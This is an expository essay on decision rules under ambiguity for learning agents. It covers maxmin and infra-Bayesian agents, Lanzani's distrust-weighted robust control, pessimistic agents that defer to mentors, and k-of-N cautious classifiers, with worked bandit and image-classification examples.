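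The maxmin agent does not need a hypothesis about a predictor that foresees its bets to be safe from one. In every distribution in its set, the question is independent of the bet. The agent is safe because it evaluates each plan under the worst distribution for that plan, which has the same effect as a predictor that sees the plan and then picks the question.

So the two-question bet shows that a single prior has to include the right hypothesis about the predictor, and that hypothesis is easy to write down here. It does not show that a rational agent must use a set of priors. The argument for the maxmin rule is stronger when nobody can write down the right hypothesis.

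### Why the right hypothesis may be unavailable

Kosoy, one of the two founders of infra-Bayesianism, thinks this is the normal situation. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, she said that "Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". A Bayesian agent must be able to compute with each of its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the agent, and the agent assigns zero probability to anything more complex. But the real world contains the agent, and often other agents that are just as complex.

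*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a version of this problem for two learning agents that play against each other. Each agent assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class. But a strategy that does well against everything in the class may itself fall outside it, and then at least one agent has a misspecified model. Finding a natural, general class that avoids this is known as the grain of truth problem, which is still open despite some progress.

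A commenter on Gelb's post objected that an agent can sometimes learn about a process it cannot simulate. Suppose the agent faces one of two functions but doesn't know which. The first gives the size of the largest group of points in a network that are all connected to each other, and the second gives the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both are very hard to compute in general. However, the agent can tell them apart by asking for the value on a network of n points that are all connected to each other, where the first function gives n and the second gives 1.

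Kosoy replied that such cases are rare and contrived. She considers it extremely implausible that any class of hypotheses that can be specified and feasibly learned would contain an exact description of the universe. That is hard to dispute, but a Bayesian may still do well with an inexact hypothesis. For example, an agent using Laplace's rule would have won most of its bets on the blocks of coin flips without ever finding the pattern.

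### Hypotheses about part of the world

Kosoy's solution is to let a hypothesis describe only part of the world. In the interview, her example is an infinite sequence of bits. One hypothesis might be that every even-numbered bit is 0, with no claim about the odd-numbered ones. An infra-Bayesian agent represents this hypothesis as the set of all distributions in which the even-numbered bits are 0. The odd-numbered bits could follow any pattern, including one that no program can compute.

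The agent has an ordinary prior over such hypotheses, and values a plan f at

sum over h of P(h) × (min over μ in h of E_μ[f])

where each hypothesis h is a set of distributions μ. It therefore weights its hypotheses as a Bayesian would, and takes the worst case only over what each hypothesis leaves open.

Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), applies this to a city that sets its traffic lights every day. The residents of one neighborhood make a steady total number of trips to the beach and the cinema, but the split between the two depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves. The system that sets the lights can learn the total, but it doesn't try to predict the split. It judges each setting by the worst possible split. For example, suppose 1,000 residents go out, and the lights make beach drivers wait 10 seconds and cinema drivers 30. In the worst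 case, everyone goes to the cinema and the total wait is 30,000 seconds. If a different setting made both groups wait 20 seconds, the total would be 20,000 seconds however they split.

### What the theory guarantees

Suppose one of the agent's hypotheses is true, in the sense that the environment always stays within the limits it sets. The value that this hypothesis guarantees is

V = max over actions a of (min over the distributions that h allows for a of the expected reward)

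An agent that knew the hypothesis could secure V in every round. Kosoy and her coauthors define a learner's regret as the amount by which its total reward over T rounds falls short of T × V. This is a weaker standard than regret against the best policy for the true environment. Suppose the hypothesis is that action A pays at least 0.5 and action B at least 0.6, while A in fact always pays 0.9 and B always pays 0.6. An agent that always chooses B has no regret under their definition, although it earns 0.3 less per round than it would by choosing A.

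A richer class of hypotheses makes the guarantee stronger. If the class also contains the true hypothesis that A pays at least 0.9, an agent with a small shortfall on every hypothesis must earn close to 0.9. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) state the general result that the agent's average reward will be comparable to, or better than, the highest value that any true hypothesis in the class guarantees.

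Kosoy proved in her thesis that for a large class of problems with linear structure, including the traffic lights, a learner can keep its total shortfall to about the square root of T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 100 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round. Appel and Kosoy gave conditions under which a class of hypotheses is learnable, and extended the square-root bound to agents that take several linked steps in each of many episodes. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient. Kosoy and Pathak found a polynomial-time algorithm for the special case where the actions and outcomes form balls and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations. They also proved that several small generalizations of this case are NP-hard, so they are unlikely to have a fast algorithm.

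Kosoy and Pathak first present a simpler learner, whose shortfall grows faster, as T^(2/3). It starts with a narrow guess about which average outcomes an adversary could produce. It picks the action with the best worst case under that guess, repeats it many times and averages the results. If the average falls outside the guess, the learner widens the guess to include it. Because the initial guess is narrow, the learner's early worst cases are too optimistic. An agent can therefore be ambiguity-averse about what a hypothesis leaves open and still be bold in finding out which hypothesis is true.

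These guarantees hold only if the class contains a true hypothesis, the agent can recover from its early mistakes, and the agent knows its reward as a function of its action and what it observes. A machine that does not know how its learned reward extends to unfamiliar situations fails the last condition, so the theorems do not apply to it directly.

### When the sets are wrong too

A maxmin agent is protected only against the possibilities its set of priors includes. Suppose such an agent, facing the two-question bet, thinks there is at most a 5% chance that the predictor is hostile, and that otherwise the question is picked at random. Its worst-case expected payoff from betting is 0.05 − 0.525 × 0.05, or about 0.02, so it bets. If the predictor is in fact always hostile, the agent loses 0.475 per round, the same as the Bayesian did.

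But a partial hypothesis can more easily be true. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives the example of a sequence of bits with a 1 at every position that is not divisible by a square larger than 1, and a 0 everywhere else. No hypothesis with finitely many states fits this sequence, so an agent could have low regret under every such hypothesis and still choose badly whenever it saw the sequence.

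An infra-Bayesian agent can instead use the simple and true hypothesis that every fourth and every ninth bit is 0, while the others can be anything. Suppose each 1 is bad for the agent. Under this hypothesis, an adversary could produce a 1 about 67% of the time, while the actual sequence has a 1 about 61% of the time. If the agent chose badly whenever it saw the sequence, the adversary would do more harm by producing the sequence than by producing as many 1s as possible, unless a 1 were far worse for the agent than a bad choice. An agent that performs well under this hypothesis therefore can't choose badly whenever it sees the sequence.

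The same post shows how weak the guarantee can be. An agent has learned that a hot stove burns it and knows nothing else about its surroundings. Suppose a burn subtracts 1 from its score and the rest of the day could subtract as much as 10, so the most the agent can guarantee itself is −10. On a good day, when nothing else goes wrong, it could touch the stove, end up at −1 and still be far above that guarantee. The theory therefore does not rule out touching the stove on good days. Hypotheses that limit how bad the rest of the day can be would help, but the post argues that a limit on average losses is hard to state without specifying a time frame. It concludes that the current guarantees are "pretty weak" but still some improvement on classical learning theory.

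### Distrust that grows with unexplained evidence

Lanzani suggests a different response to misspecification. His agent starts as a Bayesian and becomes more cautious only when its models explain the past badly. He builds on the robust control approach of the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent. They evaluate a policy by its worst case over distributions near a single trusted model, with a penalty that grows with distance from the model. Lanzani's agent has several models q with probabilities μ(q), and values an action a at

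sum over q of μ(q) × (min over p of (E_p[u(a)] + R(p‖q)/λ))

Here R(p‖q) is the relative entropy, a measure of how far p is from q, and λ measures how much the agent distrusts its models. When λ is close to 0, departures from q are penalized very heavily and the rule is nearly expected utility. When λ is large, the rule approaches the worst case over everything that has positive probability under q.

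The agent sets λ by comparing how well its best model and the best model from a much wider class fit the past. It divides the wider class's average advantage per round, in log-likelihood, by a constant c. In the coin example, this average advantage approaches 0.081. A bet on tails is worth 0.2 to an agent with no distrust, but less than 0 once λ exceeds 0.41, so with any c below 0.2 the agent eventually declines the bet. If the coin really did land heads 40% of the time, λ would go to 0 and the agent would correctly bet on tails.

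This method can also limit the losses of a Bayesian that has never considered a hostile predictor. In the two-question bet, such an agent expects to win half its bets but wins only a quarter. Its distrust grows until it refuses to bet. It sees no surprises in the rounds it sits out, so its average distrust falls and it bets again. With c at 0.1, it would bet in about 7% of rounds and lose about 0.03 per round overall, instead of 0.475. Lanzani finds similar cycles in a model of a central bank that alternates between cautious and aggressive policies.

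Lanzani also considers agents whose distrust grows more slowly or more quickly than this. If all of an agent's models are wrong and its choices eventually settle, its long-run behavior depends on how it reacts to their poor fit.

| How distrust responds to the average lack of fit | Long-run behavior |
|---|---|
| Too weakly | Expected utility under the best-fitting models |
| In proportion | Robust control around the best-fitting models |
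| Too strongly | Maxmin over every distribution the models do not rule out |

He proves that with a suitable c, the proportional rule is both safe and consistent. A rule is safe if the agent's long-run average is close to what it could have guaranteed itself, and consistent if that average is close to the best possible when one of the agent's models is right or nearly right. For some problems, no rule that reacts more weakly or more strongly is both. Expected utility is not always safe, and an agent that always applies the maxmin rule to its models is not consistent. The proof assumes that one model fits best whatever the agent does, which rules out problems where the agent learns about an action only by trying it.

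On this account, an agent that always follows a maxmin rule overreacts to evidence that its models are misspecified. Lanzani's agent is neutral toward ambiguity because it averages over its models, and it is cautious only about whether each model is accurate. A designer may prefer this to a fixed set of priors, since the caution disappears when the models work. But the agent becomes cautious only after its models have failed, so it has no protection in the first unfamiliar situation it meets.

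### Missing probability as ignorance

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of a general reinforcement learning agent. Its hypotheses correspond to programs that predict what the agent will observe. Some of these programs stop making predictions partway, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance, so the agent's probabilities for what happens next can add up to less than 1.

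Researchers usually interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies and gets no further reward. Wyeth and Hutter propose that it could instead represent ignorance. The agent's set of priors then contains every way of spreading the missing probability over possible futures. They calculate the agent's expected utility with the Choquet integral, which here equals the lowest expected utility over the set. The agent therefore follows the maxmin rule.

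If the lowest possible reward is 0, each policy has the same value under both interpretations, because the worst future is one in which the agent gets 0 forever. Otherwise the two values can differ. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent chooses it there is a 1/2 chance that the predictions stop before the reward arrives. Rewards in the first round are weighted by 1/2, those in the second by 1/4, and so on.

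| Policy | Value if missing probability means death | Value if it means ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

Always choosing action 1 is better under the death interpretation. Under the ignorance interpretation, even the worst future gives a reward of 1 per round, the lowest the example allows, so always choosing action 2 is better. The ambiguity-averse agent therefore takes action 2, which the other agent avoids as too dangerous.

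Wyeth and Hutter find that under the ignorance interpretation, a program can sometimes approximate the value of a policy from below where this is impossible under the death interpretation. But they do not think that treating the missing probability as ignorance justifies pessimism about it. They suggest that researchers might instead look for a principled way to rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add to 1.

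## A bandit with a hidden trap: what caution gains and what it costs

The theorems about infra-Bayesian agents concern what an agent can guarantee itself, not how much it gives up in return. Aryal and colleagues measured both in a small simulation of a bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and learns about an arm only by choosing it.

One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.3. The agent does not know which is which, and in a safe world that is all it has to learn. In a risky world the better arm also has a trap, which is a small chance on each pull that the agent loses 1,000. The worse arm behaves the same way in both worlds.

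The Bayesian agents had a prior probability that the world was risky. The maxmin agent had ordinary probabilities for which arm was better, but it valued each arm by its worst case across safe and risky worlds. Each agent chose the arm it valued more for the next pull.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Maxmin | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
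| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Maxmin | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

These figures fit a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull and runs of 100 pulls. On those assumptions, a pull of the trapped arm yields 0.7 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.3 on average, 9.6 less than the 0.3 from the other arm. A regret of 9.6 therefore corresponds to one pull of the trapped arm, and 609.6 to about 63 pulls. In a safe world, a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 pulls of the worse arm, each yielding 0.4 less than the better one.

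The Bayesian with the wrong prior pulled the trapped arm so often because, until a catastrophe occurs, that arm looks almost exactly like a good one. Only a catastrophe could correct the prior. An agent that keeps pulling until the first catastrophe has a 63% chance of suffering one within 100 pulls, which is close to the 65% in the table. The highest regrets, of 960, occur in runs where the agent pulled the trapped arm every time without a catastrophe, because regret here counts the expected loss from each pull, not the actual result.

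Aryal and colleagues also tried Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs before each pull and acts as if it were true. This lowered the misinformed Bayesian's median regret only to 595.2.

### The break-even point

Suppose the agent knows which arm is better, and let w be its probability that the world is risky. The better arm is worth

0.7 × (1 − w) − 9.3 × w = 0.7 − 10w

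and the worse arm is worth 0.3. The two are equal at w = 4%. A Bayesian that looks one pull ahead takes the better arm below that point and avoids it above. The same line applies while the agent is still finding out which arm is better. If q is the probability that a given arm is the better one, that arm is worth 0.3 + q × (0.4 − 10w), so above 4% the agent wants the arm that is less likely to be better.

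The risky world is the worst case for either arm. The maxmin agent therefore acts as if w were 100% and makes the same choices as any Bayesian whose w is above 4%, which is why the first two rows of the table are identical. It ignores the actual share of risky worlds, so even a record of a million earlier worlds, all safe, would not change its choice as long as the risky world stayed in its set. It also collects no evidence of its own, because pulling the worse arm reveals nothing about the trap.

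The break-even point makes the maxmin agent's success look less impressive. A Bayesian with no idea whether the world was risky, and so a prior of 50%, would also have avoided the trap. An agent would have walked into it only if it was more than 96% sure that the world was safe, and almost no worlds in the simulation were safe. The experiment is good evidence against confident wrong priors, but not against using priors in general.

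The maxmin agent's loss in safe worlds also comes partly from how Aryal and colleagues set it up. An infra-Bayesian agent can weight its hypotheses, and one that gave the risky world a weight of 1% would have pulled the better arm.

For a designer, caution here works like insurance. Over 100 pulls in a safe world, a cautious agent gets about 40 less reward than a bold agent, which pulls the better arm until the first catastrophe and then switches. In a risky world, the cautious agent gets about 609 more on average. Caution is therefore worthwhile if more than about 6% of worlds are risky. This threshold is higher than 4% because the bold agent's losses stop after the first catastrophe. When only 1% of worlds are risky, traps reduce the bold agent's reward by about 6 per run on average. The median of 0.4 doesn't reflect that loss, but the loss is still much smaller than the 40 that caution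 gives up in a safe world.

### The least favorable prior

The maxmin agent never gave the risky world a probability, yet a Bayesian could have made all its choices. The minimax theorem explains why, as it did for the plan-keeping agent. For finitely many options and a closed set C that includes all mixtures of its members, it gives

max over d of (min over P in C of E_P[u(d)]) = min over P in C of (max over d of E_P[u(d)])

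where d is an option or a lottery over options. The left side is the most the agent can guarantee itself. The distribution that gives the minimum on the right is the least favorable prior, the one under which even the best choice does worst.

The maxmin choice d\* is worth at least the common value V under every distribution in C, including the least favorable prior P\*. No choice is worth more than V under P\*, so d\* is a best choice for a Bayesian whose prior is P\*.

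With the trap, the agent's best expected payoff is the larger of 0.7 − 10w and 0.3. This reaches its minimum of 0.3 at every w from 4% to 100%, so all those priors are least favorable, including the undecided one of 50%. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, defend the maxmin rule on similar grounds. Its choices often match those of a Bayesian who spreads probability as evenly as the known facts allow, and few people would call such a Bayesian a pessimist.

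The theorem fails if the agent can't use lotteries. Without them, the patient choosing between an operation and two untried drugs takes the operation, which isn't the best choice under any single prior. He would prefer to toss a coin between the drugs, and that is a best choice under the least favorable prior, which gives him a 50% chance of carrying the gene.

This is true in general. *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* (Kuzmics, 2017) shows that someone who follows this approach always chooses as if maximizing expected utility, even though their preferences may not fit any single prior. If a choice isn't best under any prior, some lottery over the other options beats it in every state.

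Choosing by lottery helps an agent only if its opponent has to move before seeing the result. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) treats the worst case as a move by an imaginary player called Nature. If Nature moves after seeing how a coin landed, the agent gains nothing by tossing it. The predictor that foresaw everything the agent might do had the same advantage as a Nature that moves second.

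The timing of Nature's choice also matters when the agent is about to learn something. In an example from Grünwald and Halpern, an agent must guess a yes-or-no answer that is "yes" two times in three. Before guessing, it sees a signal that may be related to the answer in any way. If the agent plans before seeing the signal, it decides to ignore it and say "yes", and expects to be wrong a third of the time. If it waits until it has seen the signal, every probability of "yes" from 0 to 1 is possible, so it tosses a coin and expects to be wrong half the time. Grünwald and Halpern interpret the two answers as best replies in two different games. In the first, Nature picks the distribution before the signal. In the second, Nature picks it afterwards, so the signal is more useful to Nature than to the agent.

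### A prior that moves with the options

As with the plan-keeping agent, the prior that fits the maxmin agent's choices depends on its options. Suppose the trap's penalty is 50 instead of 1,000. The better arm is then worth 0.2 in a risky world, which is still less than 0.3, so the maxmin agent still avoids it. Avoiding it gives up 0.4 in a safe world to gain 0.1 in a risky one, so a Bayesian would now do the same only if it gave the risky world a probability of at least 80%. The prior that fits the agent's choices has therefore changed without any new evidence about how common risky worlds are.

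In a trading example adapted from *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2022), the prior needed to explain a trader's choice changes with the price. With the numbers rescaled, an asset will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100, and the trader thinks the chance of 100 is somewhere between 25% and 75%. The trader can buy one unit, sell one or do nothing. A maxmin trader does nothing at a price of 30 or 70, because the asset's average value could be as low as 25 or as high as 75, so either trade could lose money on average. A Bayesian who cared only about average profit would do nothing at 30 only if it put the chance of 100 at exactly 30%, and at 70 only if it put the chance at exactly 70%.

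Now suppose the trader must place its orders before it knows the price, and that 30 and 70 are equally likely whatever the asset is worth. An order to buy at 30 and sell at 70 earns 20 on average under every distribution in the set, so the maxmin trader places it. A Bayesian who put the chance at 50% would place the same order. Greinecker and Kuzmics prove that, quite generally, ambiguity-averse traders who can set orders for every price in advance choose only orders that a Bayesian with the same attitude to risk could also choose. The trader that decides price by price forgoes 20 on average, whatever the asset's true chances are.

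### An arm that keeps paying more

Aryal and colleagues also tested a bandit with no trap. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and Arm 2 does so with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism sets both probabilities before each pull, possibly in a way that misleads the agent. The maxmin agent compares the lowest probabilities, 0.3 and 0.4, and always pulls Arm 2.

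The agent never switches to Arm 1, no matter how long Arm 1 keeps yielding more. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, because the mechanism could make Arm 1 look attractive and then lower its reward as soon as the agent chooses it. By always pulling Arm 2, the agent loses at most 0.3 per round, when Arm 1 yields 0.7 and Arm 2 yields 0.4. An agent that always pulled Arm 1 could lose up to 0.5 per round.

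The Bayesians in this comparison were each certain of one extreme case, for example that Arm 1 pays 0.7 and Arm 2 pays 0.4. Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed range would also have chosen Arm 2, valuing the arms at 0.5 and 0.6. They are right that a Bayesian has to add a prior that the ranges do not supply, but the obvious prior does no harm here.

The two approaches do lead to different choices if Arm 1's range is 0.3 to 0.99. An agent with a uniform prior then values Arm 1 at about 0.65 and pulls it, while the maxmin agent still pulls Arm 2. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives the general rule for two options. If both can be at their lowest value at the same time, the maxmin choice is the one with the higher lowest value, regardless of the upper ends of the ranges.

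A hostile mechanism doesn't by itself justify refusing to learn. Standard algorithms for adversarial bandits choose arms at random, favoring the one that has yielded more but still sometimes trying the other. Over many rounds, their average reward is guaranteed to come close to that of whichever arm yielded more overall. Arm 2 always yields at least 0.4, so such an algorithm eventually averages nearly 0.4 or better. If Arm 1 yields 0.7 throughout, the algorithm averages nearly 0.7. The maxmin agent gets 0.4 from the first round but may never get more, because it decides each round separately, as if past rewards were uninformative.

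An agent could also minimize its worst-case regret instead of maximizing its worst-case reward. It would pull Arm 1 with probability 3/8 in each round. This lowers its greatest possible regret from 0.3 to about 0.19 per round, while its guaranteed reward falls only from 0.4 to about 0.36. It would also see how Arm 1 pays. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) finds a similar difference for agents that learn from signals of unknown precision. A maxmin agent typically learns nothing, but an agent that minimizes its worst-case regret learns even when Nature chooses the precision.

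### A pessimist with a mentor

An agent that won't try anything risky needs another way to learn what is safe. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, let the agent ask a mentor, either a human or a program known to be safe.

Like a Bayesian, their agent starts with a prior over models of the world and updates it as it goes. At each step it ranks the models by probability and takes them from the top until they cover more than a fixed share β of its belief. It then applies the maxmin rule to those models. With β at 0.95, for example, it ignores the least likely models, which together hold less than 5% of its belief, and guards against the worst of the rest.

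This candidate set responds to evidence, unlike the one in the trap bandit. Suppose the agent knows which arm is better and β is 0.96. It takes the risky world into account once that world's probability reaches 4%, which is also when a Bayesian would begin to avoid the better arm. But this match is a coincidence. If the trap's penalty were 50, the Bayesian's threshold would be 80%, and if it were 100,000, the threshold would be 0.04%. The pessimist's threshold would stay at 4% in both cases, because β doesn't depend on how bad the unlikely models are.

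To decide whether to ask the mentor to act in its place, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, then calculates how much reward the mentor would get if both were correct. The mentor acts if this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin. The mentor also acts whenever the agent's worst-case value is 0, the lowest possible on a scale from 0 to 1.

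Cohen and Hutter prove that, as time goes to infinity, the value of the agent's own policy becomes at least as high as the mentor's, and the probability that the agent asks the mentor goes to 0. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if heads earns 1, tails earns 1/2, and the mentor picks by tossing a fair coin, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event E that is not too complex to detect, the probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time by its own action is at most

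(1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the agent's prior probability for the true model of the world, and c is the ratio of a second model's prior probability to w. The second model matches the true one until E happens, and then gives a reward of 0 forever. Before E happens, no observation can distinguish the two models, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at c. If β is high enough, the second model is always in the candidate set. Causing E then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent does something else or hands over to the mentor.

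The designer doesn't need to describe E, or even to have thought of it. This is a strong guarantee against unforeseen disasters, but it requires extreme pessimism. If w is 1% and c is one in a thousand, β has to be 0.9999999 to bring the bound down to 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which should make w much larger.

The guarantee covers unprecedented events whether they are good or bad, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not cure a disease or cause an explosion until the mentor has done so. When β is so high that every action leads to a reward of 0 in some model in the set, the agent has no basis for preferring any action and does whatever the mentor does. Without a mentor, it would choose at random. Cohen and Hutter mention experiments by Gaskett (2003) in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

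They still expect a less extreme agent to be useful. To judge how far a 99% pessimistic agent would outperform a human mentor, they ask how often people overlook patterns that are 99% likely to be real, given the evidence available to them. They tentatively answer "very often". The argument is informal, and the agent needs too much computation for anyone to test it in a complex environment.

The proofs also assume that the true world is among the agent's models. So although Cohen and Hutter's pessimism and infra-Bayesianism both use the maxmin rule, the first is a way to avoid traps, while the second is mainly for agents whose models don't include the true world.

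### What a mentor can and cannot guarantee

An agent needs some outside help to guarantee a good result. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with what is in effect a choice between two doors, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. If the agent knows nothing else, neither boldness nor caution guarantees that it will choose the high-reward door.

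They also point out a weakness in earlier work on mentors, including Cohen and Hutter's, which compared the agent's performance with what the mentor could do from the agent's current position. By that measure, an agent that had already gone through the wrong door would count as a success, because the mentor could do no better from there. Cohen and Hutter's theorem about unprecedented events separately protects against going through that door.

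Plaut and colleagues measure regret against a mentor who starts from the same place as the agent and never inherits the agent's mistakes. The agent asks for help when its situation is unlike any it has seen, and they assume that what it learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. Under this and some standard assumptions, its average regret and its rate of asking go to 0. But progress may be slow. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on total regret after T steps grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constants, the bound on average regret after a million steps is about 0.03 for n = 1 and 0.53 for n = 10.

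The assumptions are necessary for results of this kind. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general, any algorithm either constantly asks its mentor for help or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The exception is when the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense.

Cohen has also applied the idea to imitation. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) gives the first finite-time error bounds for an agent in a general environment, but only for one that copies a demonstrator, not one that seeks reward. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues examined a common safety measure, which penalizes an agent for straying from a model that predicts what trusted people would do. In a new situation, a Bayesian predictor can't rule out many actions those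 people would never take, so the agent can choose one of them with little penalty. They suggest replacing the predictor with a pessimistic imitator that asks for help when it is unsure. In theory this solves the problem, but they could not test it because this imitator is also too demanding to compute.

### How the loss grows as the set widens

In the trap bandit, the reward lost to caution rises in jumps. Suppose the agent knows which arm is better and can also decline to play, which is worth 0.

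| What the set allows | What the agent does | Loss per pull if the world is safe |
|---|---|---|
| A risky world, with probability up to 3% | Pulls the better arm | 0 |
| A risky world, with probability up to 5% | Pulls the worse arm | 0.4 |
| A risky world, with any probability | Pulls the worse arm | 0.4 |
| A trap on either arm, with any probability | Declines to play | 0.7 |

Widening the range from 3% to 5% reduces the payoff by 0.4 per pull, and widening it further, to 100%, causes no additional loss. The loss next rises when a new kind of hypothesis is added, a trap on the worse arm. So which dangers a designer lists can matter more than how precisely they bound each one.

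Where an agent can experiment, a wider set also affects how much it learns. *Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem* (2021) finds that ambiguity aversion acts like a fee on each use of the unknown arm. The more averse the agent is, the higher the fee and the less worthwhile it is to experiment. But ambiguity can also increase experimentation. In *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (2017), an agent can pay to draw samples from an ambiguous urn before it decides whether to bet on that urn or on one with known odds. As the ambiguity increases, the agent at first takes more samples, but beyond a certain point it takes none and immediately bets on the known odds.

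Robust reinforcement learning has a similar threshold. Researchers often build the set by starting from one model and including every distribution whose relative entropy from it is at most some δ. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) shows that when δ is small, an agent needs about as much data as in ordinary reinforcement learning. But once δ reaches log(1/p), where p is the smallest nonzero probability in the model, the set includes distributions in which the least likely event is certain. The agent then has to plan for the worst path the model allows, however improbable. For a trap that springs on 1% of pulls, the threshold is a δ of about 4.6. Even a δ of 0.05 allows the trap to spring on about 5.5% of pulls.

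## Images unlike the training data: many learned rewards and no agreed prior

Many systems receive no rewards after training, so when one of them meets something new, it never finds out how good its choice was, whereas an agent that fell into the last section's trap would have seen its loss. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) built a small agent to see whether it could learn to be careful in such situations without safety rules written for each task.

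### An agent that can ask for help

The agent sees an image of a handwritten digit and chooses one of eleven actions. Ten of them each name a digit and give a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The eleventh always gives 0.25. Mohammedalamen and colleagues call it asking for help, but the agent sees only an action number and has to learn what reward it gives. After training on 60,000 digits, the agent sees pictures of clothing or letters of the alphabet and receives no rewards.

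An ordinary agent fits one neural network to the rewards and takes the action with the highest predicted reward. When it sees a boot, it names a digit if it predicts a reward above 0.25 for any of the ten digits. Such agents asked for help on less than 2% of the clothing images.

Many reward functions fit the digits equally well but give different values to an image of a boot. Mohammedalamen and colleagues sampled these functions by training 2,000 networks on the same digit images, each with different random starting weights and a different image order. The networks make nearly the same predictions for digits, but their predictions for the boot vary.

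### The worst k of N

The agent's policy gives each action a probability. It starts out random and improves over 100 rounds, using a method that Katherine Chen and Michael Bowling published in 2012. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw N of the networks at random.
2. Calculate what the current policy would earn according to each of them.
3. Keep the k networks that give the lowest totals, and average their rewards.
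4. Shift the policy toward the actions that would have earned more under that average.

There are 2,000 networks because there are a hundred rounds, each using up to 20 networks. If k equals N, the agent maximizes its average reward over the networks. If k is 1 and N is very large, it comes close to the maxmin rule. The most cautious setting in the experiments was 1-of-20, which roughly maximizes the average reward over the worst 5% of the networks.

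Suppose a share q of the networks predict a reward of 1 for calling a boot an 8, and the rest predict 0. Under 1-of-20, this answer is worth 1 only if all 20 networks drawn predict 1, so its value is q²⁰. This exceeds the 0.25 from asking for help only if q is above 93%. Under 1-of-10 the threshold is 87%, and under 10-of-10 it is 25%.

The agent can also hedge by choosing between answers at random. If half the networks predict a reward of 1 for answering 8 and the other half predict a reward of 1 for answering 5, tossing a coin between the two has a predicted reward of 0.5 under every network, which is better than asking for help. If the networks split evenly among five digits, the best hedge has a predicted reward of only 0.2, so the agent asks for help.

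### What the agent did

| Images | 1-of-20, one image at a time | 1-of-20, all images together | Single network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 89% | 29% | under 2% |
| Letters | 68% | 6% | about 1% |

The table shows how often each agent asked for help. This caution did little harm on familiar digits, where every k-of-N policy was between 96.9% and 99.4% accurate and even 1-of-20 asked for help on only about 3% of the digits.

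In the journal version, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) varied the reward for asking for help, which changed these figures. When the reward was 0.5, the cautious agents asked for help on almost every unfamiliar image, but the 1-of-20 agent also asked on 7.6% of the digits, and its accuracy fell to 92%. When the reward was 0.1, the cautious agents asked less often. The designer therefore partly determines how cautious an agent looks by setting this reward.

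The two 1-of-20 columns differ because one takes the worst case for each image separately and the other takes it over all the images together. Suppose each network predicts 1 for the agent's answer on a random 70% of the images and 0 on the rest. The chance that all 20 networks in a draw predict 1 on a given image is less than one in a thousand, so an agent that judges each image separately almost always asks for help. Over 10,000 images, each network's predictions average about 0.7, and the lowest of the 20 averages is about 0.69, so an agent that judges all the images together would never ask. In the actual experiment, the agent that judged them together still asked on 29% of the clothing, perhaps partly because a network that gives a low value to one boot tends to do the same for other boots.

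Neither way of judging is clearly right. An agent that takes the worst case separately for each image guards against a different reward function each time, although at most one can be correct. This is too pessimistic for a program that will sort thousands of similar images, but it makes sense for a single, very important decision. The designer of a plan-keeping agent faced the same choice about how much one plan should cover.

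### Caution without a safe action

A designer could get much the same behavior with the rule "if the image is unfamiliar, choose action eleven". Mohammedalamen and colleagues therefore designed a task with no help action. An agent that names the digit a earns a + 1 if it is right and loses (a + 2)/9 if it is wrong. Answering 0 can win 1 or lose 0.22, while answering 9 can win 10 or lose 1.22. If all digits are equally common, a blind guess loses 0.1 on average, whichever digit the agent names. When shown images of clothing, the more cautious agents tended to name lower digits, which limited their possible losses.

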